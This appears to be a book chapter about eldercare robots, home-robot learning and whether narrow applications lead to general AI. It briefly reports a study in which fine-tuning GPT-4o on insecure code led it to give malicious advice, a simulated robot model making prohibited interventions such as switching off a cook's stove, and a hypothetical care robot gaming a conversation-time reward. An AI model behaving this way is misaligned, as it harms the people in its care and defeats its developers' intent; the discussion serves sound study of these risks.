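Nolla's system only has to handle patients with acne, but a robot that looks after an old person at home has to deal with whatever problems come up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chose eldercare as a test of general intelligence for this reason. He already had experience with robots built for one fixed task, having co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

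### One robot in one house

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in conversation. Rather stupid chatbots had done well on the test. He imagined a robot that would live with an old man named Rodney for ten or twenty years and help him physically so he could stay in his own home.

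| | What the job requires |
|---|---|
| Perceive | Who is in the house, sometimes from a glimpse of their clothes; whether Rodney is unsteady; what he means by "the red thing over there" |
| Know | His medical data; which visitors are relatives, friends, regular helpers or people to keep out; what each of them has already heard about his health |
| Do | Tidy up, reach high shelves, cook suitable meals, help him in and out of bed and in the bathroom |
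| Negotiate | When to push him to do things for himself; what to tell his daughter; whose instructions to follow as he declines |

The job also changes over the years. Rodney's speech gets harder to follow, and the grandchild who was a baby when the robot arrived may become a doctor.

In one of Brooks's examples, the robot is helping Rodney out of bed and notices that his pyjamas are wet. Rodney asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks uses this to raise a question about privacy, but a good carer would think about several other things first. If the floor is wet too, Rodney could slip, so the floor matters more than the laundry. A sock beside the bed can stay there for now, unless it is on the way to the bathroom. Rodney is probably cold and embarrassed, and he won't want to discuss it at breakfast in front of his grandchild. Nearly every adult knows these things, and nobody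 would think to write them in a care plan.

Handling the episode also takes specialised knowledge. One accident may mean nothing, but several in a week could come from an infection or a new medication, in which case the doctor should be told. A medical program could supply the possible causes. The robot would still have to recognise that wet pyjamas are a reason to consult the program, and then weigh the answer against the wishes of an adult who is entitled to some privacy. Brooks expects early care robots to handle such questions with built-in rules, which will sometimes seem inhuman.

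### Grace

Goertzel's best-known project in this field is Grace, a humanoid robot from Awakening Health, a joint venture between SingularityNET and Hanson Robotics. Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, said its main purpose was to relieve loneliness among old people in care homes. Grace could hold a conversation, lead a meditation, record someone's life story and take basic measurements such as temperature and pulse. None of this involves lifting, cooking or cleaning, so it is a much smaller job than looking after Rodney.

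Grace's software combined OpenCog with language models and neural networks for vision. Hanson's better-known robot Sophia had to handle a wide variety of interactions and used OpenCog only occasionally. Adams said Grace's narrower focus on healthcare had made it easier to use more sophisticated AI, which is a sensible argument for starting with an application. She also said Grace could respond to unfamiliar situations "just like a human would", but nothing published supports that.

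Grace was due to move to Hyperon in late 2022 or early 2023, and Adams expected the move to be a major step towards general intelligence. In October 2023, Goertzel and his co-authors were still describing a Hyperon memory for Grace's language models as something to develop. No results from Grace running on Hyperon seem to have appeared since.

There is similarly little evidence about how Grace affected the people it met. *Robot Grace to Make Personal Appearance at AMMG Conference* (Morris, 2022) reported that several of the robots were in two eldercare pilots, but gave no results. Goertzel told Morris that large-scale manufacture would probably begin the next year, once supply problems had eased. Goertzel was also about to give a talk whose title referred to a "fusion" of biomedical knowledge with Grace. Such a fusion would have joined the two fields in his proposal, but no published account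 seems to show Grace using biomedical knowledge in its work with residents.

*Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness in long-term care* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a controlled trial of Grace. The researchers intended to recruit 74 lonely residents of three Canadian care homes. Half would spend 30 minutes with Grace twice a week for eight weeks, and the others would have the homes' ordinary activities. The researchers chose the homes for their busy social programmes, so Grace would have been compared with a strong alternative. One researcher had worked for Awakening Health, but the people measuring the outcomes would not have known who had met the robot.

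The Lady Davis Institute's trial, *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*, never took place. Its registry entry lists it as withdrawn, with no participants and no reason given.

Goertzel has since helped develop another robot, Codey, at Mind Children. Codey kept interrupting the company's chief executive, Chris Kudla, during a June 2026 USA Today interview that appears in ISPR's *Is humanoid robot Codey future of embodied AGI in education, healthcare?* (2026). Kudla said the robot could not reliably recognise emotions unless people exaggerated them. This would be a serious weakness in a care home, because Parkinson's disease and depression can leave a person's face almost expressionless.

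### What companion robots achieve

Researchers have tested some other companion robots much more thoroughly. The best known is PARO, a furry robotic seal that responds to touch and sound. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and her colleagues published a trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, some had a PARO with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care.

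In video recordings, residents with the working PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. Its only clear advantage over the switched-off version was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. A standard agitation scale showed no difference between the three groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, which requires no intelligence.

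The reported benefit of ElliQ, a talking tabletop device that starts conversations and gives reminders, is more impressive but less well supported. New York State gave the device to hundreds of older people and reported that their loneliness fell by 95 per cent. That figure came from users' own reports, without a control group, and people who disliked the device had less reason to keep using it and answer questions about it.

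*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* covers several smaller studies, with mixed results. In one, 30 older people living alone had a care robot for two months and 30 did not. The researchers reported significant effects on loneliness, isolation and depression. In another, 15 people became less lonely after repeated sessions with LOVOT, a small robot made for cuddling, but the study had no control group. Some users of a third robot, Hyodol, seemed less lonely or depressed, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

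The review also describes interviews with 25 people in London and Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. The interviewees saw the appeal of its company, but were concerned about slow replies, awkward turn-taking, shallow conversation and privacy. They also worried that the robot would replace human contact. Faster and better language models should help with the speed, turn-taking and depth of conversation, but not with the worry about human contact.

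Care homes are already adopting companion robots without waiting for better evidence. A child-sized robot called Robin (unrelated to FutureHouse's system of the same name) was in use in 30 American health care facilities by September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). UC Davis (2026) has begun a long-term study of another companion robot, Abi, with weekly observations in the dementia unit of a retirement community near Sacramento.

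### The work that robots make for staff

Some studies also show that the robots need human help. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* describes research with PARO in four Canadian care homes since 2016 and a year-long study of LOVOT with 36 participants. Sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes and required support from relatives, students or staff.

The anthropologist James Wright found the same problem in a Japanese care home, where he did the fieldwork for his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. The home tried a lifting machine called Hug, a small humanoid called Pepper, and PARO. Staff soon gave up on Hug because wheeling it from room to room took too long. One resident became so attached to PARO that she would not eat or go to bed without it. When Pepper led exercise classes, a staff member had to stand next to it and copy its movements to get residents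 to join in.

Wright studied one home, and its robots were primitive by today's standards. But the trouble with Hug was that it didn't fit in with carers' other work, not that it lifted people badly. A robot must fit in to save work, and this is a large part of what Brooks wanted his test to measure.

Waseda University in Tokyo is developing AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot that could take on more of the physical work. In a demonstration in early 2025, it gently rolled a cooperative man onto his side, as carers do to change an incontinence pad or prevent bedsores. Rolling a frightened resident who grabs the robot's arm halfway through would be much harder. AIREC's lead researcher, Shigeki Sugano, expected such robots to be ready for care homes around 2030, at an initial price of at least 10 million yen.

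The University of New Hampshire is testing a dementia-care robot in people's homes. According to the Concord Monitor, one man at first wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive. A researcher said it had begun to affect his sense of independence. The advice was correct and he had agreed to it, so to avoid bothering him, the robot would have needed to notice that he had changed his mind.

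### From web pages to arm movements

Most of these companions do not do housework. The robots that can do it have improved largely through vision-language-action models, the same type of model that did badly in simulated tests of common sense involving hidden mugs and cluttered tables.

Developers usually start with a model that has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. That data includes a vast number of pictures of kitchens, so the model can tell a drying rack from a bookshelf. The developers then turn recordings of robot movements into short codes and train the model to predict these codes as if they were words. Because the same network handles pictures, words and movements, what it learned about plates from photographs can help a robot arm find a plate it has never touched.

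Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. Given the camera images *o* and a command *c*, such as "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes a smaller task *s*, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces the movement *a*. In terms of probabilities:

P(a, s | o, c) = P(s | o, c) × P(a | o, s)

The first factor on the right covers the choice of what to do next, which requires most of the common sense, and the second covers the skill of doing it. Developers can improve each with different data. For instance, people gave a robot spoken-style instructions one step at a time, and π0.5 learned from these to choose better steps but learned no new movements.

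This design has a drawback for care work. The command *c* does not appear in the second factor, so it can affect the movement only through the smaller task. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to pass a resident her cup slowly because the resident's wrist hurts. If the model shortens this to "pass the cup", the part that moves the arm receives no information about her wrist.

### What happened when training became broader

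In 2023, a large group of laboratories ran an early test of broad training by pooling recordings from 22 types of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. Where laboratories had little data of their own, a model trained on the pooled recordings succeeded about 50 per cent more often than their own methods. Where they already had plenty, a small model gained nothing from the pooled recordings, but a much larger one improved.

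π0.5 used this collection along with many other sources. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in around 100 homes. But 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web.

In tests in three real homes that were not in its training data, the model consistently put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, although the scoring gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes counted as about 50 per cent. More controlled comparisons took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms.

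Performance in the mock homes generally rose as the number of homes in the training data increased from 3 to 104. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. The researchers then removed all the other data sources and trained a model only on the chores. This specialist did much worse than the broadly trained model, even when it had trained on recordings from the test rooms and the broadly trained model had not.

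They also removed the sources separately:

| Data removed | What got worse |
|---|---|
| Fixed robot arms in many homes | Household tasks and following instructions |
| Various robots in laboratories | Household tasks and following instructions |
| Web pictures and questions | Handling unfamiliar types of object and choosing the next step, but not the household tasks overall |
| People's step-by-step instructions | Choosing the next step |

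Web data therefore helped mainly with recognising things and deciding what to do. The skill of moving things came from robot data, including data from robots with different bodies doing different jobs. This is transfer between tasks, which the route through specialised applications also needs. But here a single model trained on all the data together, and the tasks were much more alike than gene analysis and nursing are.

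Black and colleagues also tried adding common sense from outside by letting GPT-4 choose the steps while π0.5 controlled the arms. This did worse than every other arrangement they tested. GPT-4 had no training on robot data, so its choices may not have suited what the arms could do.

More recent work puts this result in doubt. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares π0.5 with Pigey, a system that adds an agent to direct the robot's skills. When told to move a named object, π0.5 succeeded in 95 per cent of trials on a real robot. It could put an aubergine on a plate, but when asked for the item that belongs in ratatouille, it failed all five times. It also failed whenever it had to find something to mend a mug or the object that controls a cursor, while Pigey succeeded every time at all three tasks.

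The model that π0.5 was built on had very probably learned what goes into ratatouille. Like the language model in the imaginary cholera ward, the system may have had the knowledge but not used it when needed. Pigey's success suggests that a separate layer for deciding what to do can fix this, at least for short tabletop tasks tested five times each.

Longer tasks are still difficult for that sort of arrangement. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested general models operating robots in simulated homes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83 per cent for carrying objects in four tasks but completed none of the tasks, since a robot can move objects without getting them all to the right places.

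### Thirty strange homes

The largest recent test comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it announced that robots running its model Helix 2.5 had tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 homes they had never entered. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a model without Figure's broad pretraining. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the full count of 237 successes in 420 trials.

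According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room to pass, and any safety intervention counted as a failure. Both models had the same design and had learned the three chores from the same recordings made in other homes. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's huge collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities.

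Figure ran the test itself and compared its model with a weak one that was trained from scratch. A model that began with web knowledge, as Figure's earlier Helix 02 did, would have been a stronger comparison. Still, 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much task data to perform as well in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where it had trained.

Helix 2.5's breadth came from watching people act, because it did not start from a model trained on the web. That kind of everyday knowledge may be more useful for making beds, but it would help less with deciding what to tell Rodney's daughter.

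*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) summarises a Toyota Research Institute study that found the same advantage for broad training. Across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, a broadly pretrained model that Toyota then fine-tuned did at least as well as single-task specialists on nearly every task. Rivière and Denain add that most robots already in commercial use do simpler jobs, such as picking items in a warehouse, where purpose-built systems work well.

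### Home robots at the end of 2026

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain rated six household tasks by how close robots were to doing them outside the laboratory. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom rated highest, with reasonable success in controlled conditions and some evidence from new homes. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success folding T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent with harder items such as jeans. Robots had significant limits in cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish and watering plants. Cooking was still at an early stage, and no robot had learned new recipes from a few demonstrations.

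Helix 2.5 has since brought progress in tidying and making beds, but none of the six tasks involves touching a person. Some robots are learning skills useful to carers. For example, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that can pick out individual pills. Giving someone the right pill also requires knowing who they are and whether they have already had it.

People still do part of the robots' work remotely. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the 1X NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, comes with remote supervision by a company expert for chores it cannot do alone. MIT Technology Review found that it needed a remote operator for most tasks. A picture accompanying *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) shows an engineer standing at the back, operating the robot.

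Remote operation could make care robots useful years before they can work alone, and one operator might look after several homes. But it also lets a stranger see into the bedroom through the robot's cameras. If Rodney asked such a robot not to mention his pyjamas, somebody at the company might already have seen them.

Reliability is improving quickly for repeated tasks. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes a model that its developer, Generalist, considers good enough for production work. Even at 99 per cent, a robot that did 30 jobs a day would fail about twice a week, which would be tolerable for carrying towels but not for lifting a person.

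Steve Wozniak's test, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, falls between these achievements and real care in difficulty. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot making espresso for hours on a professional machine it had trained with. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot would have to find the coffee, cups and machine, then work out the controls. Rivière and Denain list unfamiliar appliance controls among the unsolved problems, and π0.5 had persistent trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles.

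No robot seems to have passed Wozniak's test reliably in public. Knowledge about coffee is probably no longer the main obstacle, since a current general model could explain most coffee machines from a photograph. Passing would show that a robot can cope with new rooms and objects, but the test does not require it to deal with another person.

### Could a care robot be safe without being general?

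Robots can clearly do some jobs safely without good judgement. PARO cannot hurt anyone very badly, and autonomous wheelchairs already carry passengers around Narita Airport in Japan. Brooks points out that a dishwasher cannot move into the living room and empty its water on the floor. It is safe because of what it physically cannot do, so nobody has to teach it good judgement.

Some of this protection could be built into a much more capable robot. The robots that ran π0.5 had no separate system for detecting collisions, which may be acceptable when handling dishes but would be reckless near someone with brittle bones. A care robot should have limits on speed and force that hold regardless of what its model outputs. Engineers can test these limits without testing every situation that might arise in a home.

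Limits on force do not prevent actions that are gentle but wrong. *HomeLoop* (2026) describes simulated homes in which Gemma, one of Google's smaller open models, controlled a robot and household devices. The model made no prohibited interventions in the main test house, but it made 15 in other homes, and in seven of eight homes it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home.

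A larger model would probably do better. A developer could also forbid the robot to touch the stove, but then it would leave the stove on if Rodney fell asleep with a pan on the heat. A rule that covered both cases would need to distinguish someone who is cooking from someone who has forgotten about it, and old people do many things slowly enough for the two to look alike.

A narrow robot is safe only as long as someone else is responsible for whatever it misses. A machine that only lifts or only delivers meals can work safely in a care home with enough staff. Brooks's robot is often alone with Rodney, so failing to notice something can harm him as much as a clumsy movement.

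A more realistic design for the next few years would combine broad understanding with a short list of permitted actions, rather like the acne service in Utah. The robot might understand most of what happens in the house but only talk, fetch light objects and call for help. Calling too often would be acceptable at first, since a false alarm does much less harm than an undiscovered fall. The robot would still need some judgement about when to call, because an owner who grew tired of false alarms could switch it off.

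## Does building narrow applications lead towards general intelligence?

A care robot that can only talk, fetch light objects and call for help could be well worth building. But Goertzel's proposal also requires that building it bring general intelligence closer. Supporters of this route expect applications to provide money, data and reusable software, and Goertzel adds that care work may give a future AGI better values.

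### What applications are supposed to contribute

A research group that sells a product can pay its programmers for years without persuading an investor that AGI is near. But customers pay to have their own problems solved. If a care home's robot keeps bumping into meal trolleys, the quickest fix may be a rule that is no use anywhere else. The income helps research only if enough money and staff time are left over after such work.

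Applications also present a program with cases that its developers would never have invented, such as Rodney's wet pyjamas. But the world contains far more detail than a program can process, so developers usually select and format the data beforehand. This improves the application, but the entrepreneur Peter Voss observed in *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002) that the extra intelligence then "resides in the human, not the software". For example, the developers of Rejuve's age calculator chose its variables, so the program never had to work out which facts about a person matter.

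Some feedback from applications did reach OpenCog's designers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Goertzel said they were rewriting the system partly because the Cisco project had exposed its awkward connection to neural networks. The system also checked complex data types too slowly, and ran on dozens of machines when he wanted ten thousand. But these are all engineering faults, and Goertzel said the core approach and its mathematics had not changed. Developers building a jaywalking detector can discover that a graph is slow, but they are much less likely to discover that the theory of mind behind it is wrong.

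The case for reusable software has some support, since Goertzel's consulting business used OpenCog for language processing, robot control and financial analysis. But Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) explain in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that preparing a program to work closely with others inside OpenCog tends to take more effort than preparing a similar program to run alone. A team with a customer and a deadline therefore has a good reason to write the standalone version.

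Goertzel argues that the ethics of today's narrow AI projects may affect the first human-level AGIs, because he expects those AGIs to combine many components, some of them from practical narrow AI (*The General Theory of General Intelligence*, 2021). This can't be true of every component. An obstacle-avoidance program taken from a care robot, for example, wouldn't make an AGI kinder. The effect would have to come from what a system learns while doing its narrow task. There is some evidence that narrow training can change a general model's behaviour broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

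Even so, a system could learn to provide care without valuing the people it cares for. Goertzel and colleagues quote his remark that people's main ethical problem is that they tend to put themselves or their tribe first, rather than that they don't know what is right. Working in a care home could teach a system a lot about what residents need, but what it puts first would depend more on what its developers reward. If they reward time spent in conversation, the robot may learn to keep a resident talking when her daughter is trying to ring.

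### The first-step fallacy

A successful application is not necessarily a step towards AGI, even if it brings in money, data and software. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the assumption that it is one the first-step fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus describing the fallacy as the belief that AI has been "inching along a continuum" since the earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

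A monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon gets a few metres closer, but climbing can't take it any further once it reaches the top. Adding rules to MYCIN, one disease at a time, would have been the same limited kind of progress.

Some AGI researchers share the worry. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote, repeats a warning from two designers of general architectures that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already has. The roadmap also quotes Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn any job, rather than special-purpose systems to automate individual jobs.

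Dreyfus's argument shows that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but it doesn't show that building narrow applications can't lead to general intelligence. He also sometimes misjudged what computers would be unable to do. He suggested that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be fast enough for ping-pong, which robots now play against people. Papert (1968) mocked this suggestion in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

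Mitchell's own examples of supposed first steps, which include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz champion Watson and the language model GPT-3, have also had different outcomes. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside games. GPT-3's successors include GPT-6 Astra, so "first step" now looks like a fair description of GPT-3, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2020. It was already clear then that GPT-3 could do a great many things, though rather badly, whereas Deep Blue excelled only at chess.

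### Are narrow and general intelligence on one scale?

Mitchell considers it a mistake to place narrow and general intelligence on a single continuum, partly because a lack of common sense has repeatedly stopped narrow systems from becoming general. She also points to shortcut learning, in which a program finds statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. If MOSES did sort the supercentenarians' genomes by laboratory, its perfect score came from a shortcut and brought it no closer to understanding ageing.

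Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on a framework that treats intelligence as continuous, with several dimensions, and calls for systems that are both highly capable and highly general. On a chart with capability on the vertical axis and generality on the horizontal one, Deep Blue would be near the top and far to the left. Its developers could have kept improving its chess without moving it to the right. The framework therefore counters Mitchell's claim that there is no continuum, but it doesn't refute most of her objection to narrow applications.

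Goertzel, who also sees the difference as one of degree, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that researchers could approach human-level AGI from two directions. They could make commercial narrow AI more general, or they could take theoretical learning programs that are completely general but need impossible amounts of computing, and specialise them for human goals and real computers. He said he thought of human-level AGI in the second way. This is surprising from the best-known advocate of starting from applications, unless the applications are meant only to support the research.

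### Buying skill

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has a different objection, which is that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task if they have unlimited training data or can build in unlimited knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and has several weights, but its core for a single task is:

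learning efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the test differs more from what the system has already met. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge schedule nurses' shifts equally well in an unfamiliar hospital, but the first learned from a hundred old rotas and the second from a million. The hospital would see no difference between them, yet the first would be much more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it needed less experience to reach the same skill. Handwritten rules also count against a system under this definition, so a company that writes a thousand rules for a customer improves its product without making the system any better at learning.

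A company could answer this objection by publishing how much data, programming and staff time each new application needed to reach a useful standard. If the tenth field took far less work than the first and was just as unfamiliar, the shared system would probably be getting better at learning. OpenCog has had enough applications for such a comparison but does not seem to have published one.

Chollet's objection also applies to language models, since they learn from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. That makes their results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 more informative than high scores on standard exams.

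### Why an unfinished AGI might lose to a simple program

Another argument against the route comes from Goertzel's own theory. His *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) starts from the idea that a mind has several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, skills and experiences, each with its own way of creating knowledge. Synergy between these methods is supposed to help each one overcome combinatorial explosions, where there are too many possibilities to search, as with chains of inference in a large Atomspace. Goertzel restated this idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the relations between them, hoping it would help to prove theorems about how synergy relates to general intelligence.

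Goertzel and Wigmore worked out what the idea implies for unfinished systems. They imagine an AGI that needs ten components:

1. With all ten, it has human-level intelligence.
2. With eight, it is severely impaired.
3. With six or seven, it may hardly be able to do anything.
4. For any particular task, there is a much simpler program that does better than six of the components working together.

They call this combination "tricky cognitive synergy". It would mean a narrow program could beat an unfinished AGI on any test of partial progress, including Wozniak's coffee test. They conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry too much about a lack of impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of a human brain might not be much use either.

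If they are right, selling early versions of an AGI is a poor way to pay for it. A company that ran a call centre on six of the ten components would lose its customers to a rival with a simpler program. It could use the simpler program itself, but then its customers would not be testing the AGI. Applications could still fund the work, as in the support reading of Goertzel's proposal, but they would be unlikely to grow into the AGI.

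The component reading has a further problem. Goertzel said on the podcast that the brain's networks evolved together and adapted to one another, and were not "separate black boxes that were then glommed together". A gene-analysis program and a care robot from different teams would start out separate in this way, so their developers would probably have to rebuild much of both to get the close cooperation his theory requires.

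Tricky synergy also makes failure hard to recognise, because a promising project and a hopeless one could both produce weak results for years. Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing, and say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of progress. In the discussion below their article, the researcher Richard Loosemore proposed checking how a system had learned its skills. Goertzel replied that developers could fake this learning by programming the finished skills in advance and revealing them in stages.

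Another participant, Russell Wallace, suggested a test of many different tasks. This seems a better answer, especially if outsiders choose the tasks after the system is built. The argument assumes that each task has its own shortcut, but a narrow program would then need hundreds of shortcuts for tasks its developers had not seen. A promising but unfinished AGI should start to look better than a narrow program on such a test.

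Language models also fit the theory poorly. Companies sold each generation while working on the next, and progress was visible on many tests at once. Goertzel could reply that language models are not unfinished AGIs in his sense. But then the excuse for weak intermediate results would apply only to designs like his own, and critics could fairly ask why anyone should choose one.

### Voss and the "Narrow AI Trap"

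Voss tried to avoid the problem by starting with general ability. In 2002 he planned a series of small, general prototypes, with separate development tracks for commercial performance. He accepted that generality could limit performance on specific tasks, writing that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illnesses.

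His company has since alternated between research and business. In *The Secret is Out*, an undated account of the company's plans, Voss says it had an AGI prototype around 2019 that gave several impressive demonstrations. Shortly afterwards, the company turned to call centres. To make the system reliable quickly, the developers added many handwritten rules about language, logic and the customers' businesses. Voss calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and says the company stepped into it knowingly.

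A company would find this trap hard to leave because adding a rule is the sensible choice each time. If callers keep using an unexpected phrase to cancel an order, a programmer can add a rule for it that afternoon, while teaching the system to work out such phrases for itself might take a year. Yet handwritten knowledge tends to lose eventually to general methods with more computing power, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson".

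In late 2024 the company returned to AGI. It removed all the handwritten rules and specialised code from its latest commercial engine and built a new system on what remained. Its years in business had therefore produced some reusable software, but this did not include the rules that made the product reliable.

The financial benefit to Voss's research is harder to assess. He says the commercial version brought in more than 100 million dollars in revenue, but he doesn't say how much was left after the costs of serving customers. The team has 12 people, and he describes its small size as by far the biggest challenge. He wants about 50 more people so that he can reach adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months. The business has clearly not given his research the staff he thinks it needs.

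About half of the team designs lessons and tests for the system, which learns in roughly the order a child does. Voss reports that it reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work. This would be impressive if the system learned from as little data as a child does, and Chollet wants developers to measure this kind of efficiency. Outsiders would need to test it on tasks that the lessons did not cover.

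### OpenCog's forecast for 2021

OpenCog's applications had longer to lead towards general intelligence. In 2011 the project forecast an artificial scientist and human-level AGI by 2021, and neither arrived. In 2020, Goertzel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenCog had "not yet been cashed out in an AGI system", to the disappointment of everyone involved. The consulting projects had used OpenCog behind the scenes, but he said they were not the AGI goal.

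Goertzel blames a lack of funding. He is probably partly right, since the companies behind today's strongest models have spent far more than OpenCog ever had. But applications were supposed to help solve the funding problem. If the project still lacked money after years of commercial work, that is evidence against one of the main reasons for building applications.

The explanation is also hard to test, because a poor design would have missed the deadline too. It would be more convincing if the project had said in advance what it could achieve with a given budget, then met those smaller targets when it got the money. The 2023 forecast of human-level AGI in three to ten years could still come true by 2033.

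### Watson goes to hospital

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each one with many separate programs, and combined the scores using weights it had learned from old quiz questions. Mitchell notes that IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Cancer care became one of its most prominent uses.

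Adams and colleagues wrote in 2012 that using Watson in other fields, even insurance or call centres, would require significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant data. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

Cancer treatment was much harder for Watson than *Jeopardy!*, which had thousands of old questions with agreed answers. Oncologists often disagree about treatment, and important facts about a patient may be hard to find in abbreviated notes. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson partly on invented patients, so its advice tended to reflect that one hospital's preferences.

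In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. In one test case, the patient had lung cancer and severe bleeding, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. This error closely resembles MYCIN's mistake with cholera more than thirty years earlier. By 2018 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already given up on its own Watson project after spending about 62 million dollars. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

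A defender of the applications route could reasonably say that IBM left out common sense, the third step of the proposal, and that a system that checked each recommendation against basic medical knowledge might have caught the error. But this also means that Watson's success at the quiz had not given it that knowledge, even though the quiz covered almost every subject.

### Does training in one field help in another?

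Companies seldom run controlled tests of whether work in one field helps in another. Researchers can run such tests on language models by training one further on mathematics alone, then testing it on other tasks. They usually compare reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own solutions, with imitation, in which it learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. DeepSeek's final model learned from its specialist models by imitation.

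Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that had done well at mathematics. Most had failed to carry their gains over to other fields. The researchers then took one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems by each method. These are the average scores in per cent:

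| Type of test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday knowledge | 46 | 21 | 53 |

(The published average for science, coding, planning and medicine after reinforcement learning is 60, but the four scores behind it average 51.)

Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved reasoning outside mathematics, but imitation seriously damaged the model's more ordinary abilities. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less. It mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task. This makes sense, because training a model on its own solutions should have less effect on how it writes about everything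 else.

Some of the improvement may not be transfer, however. About two-thirds of the gain in the second row of the table comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 11 to 65 per cent. The score rose slightly more after imitation. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. The original model had not been trained to answer questions, so it may often have failed to give its answer in a usable form.

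Results from a smaller Qwen model strengthen this suspicion. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of it by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from a single field, then tested each copy on all four fields. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
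| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, yet training on them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any practice at reasoning helped it use what it had learned. The science test had four options per question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model began at about 10 per cent and was still below 20 after training on mathematics, so at least part of that gain must have come from giving usable answers more often.

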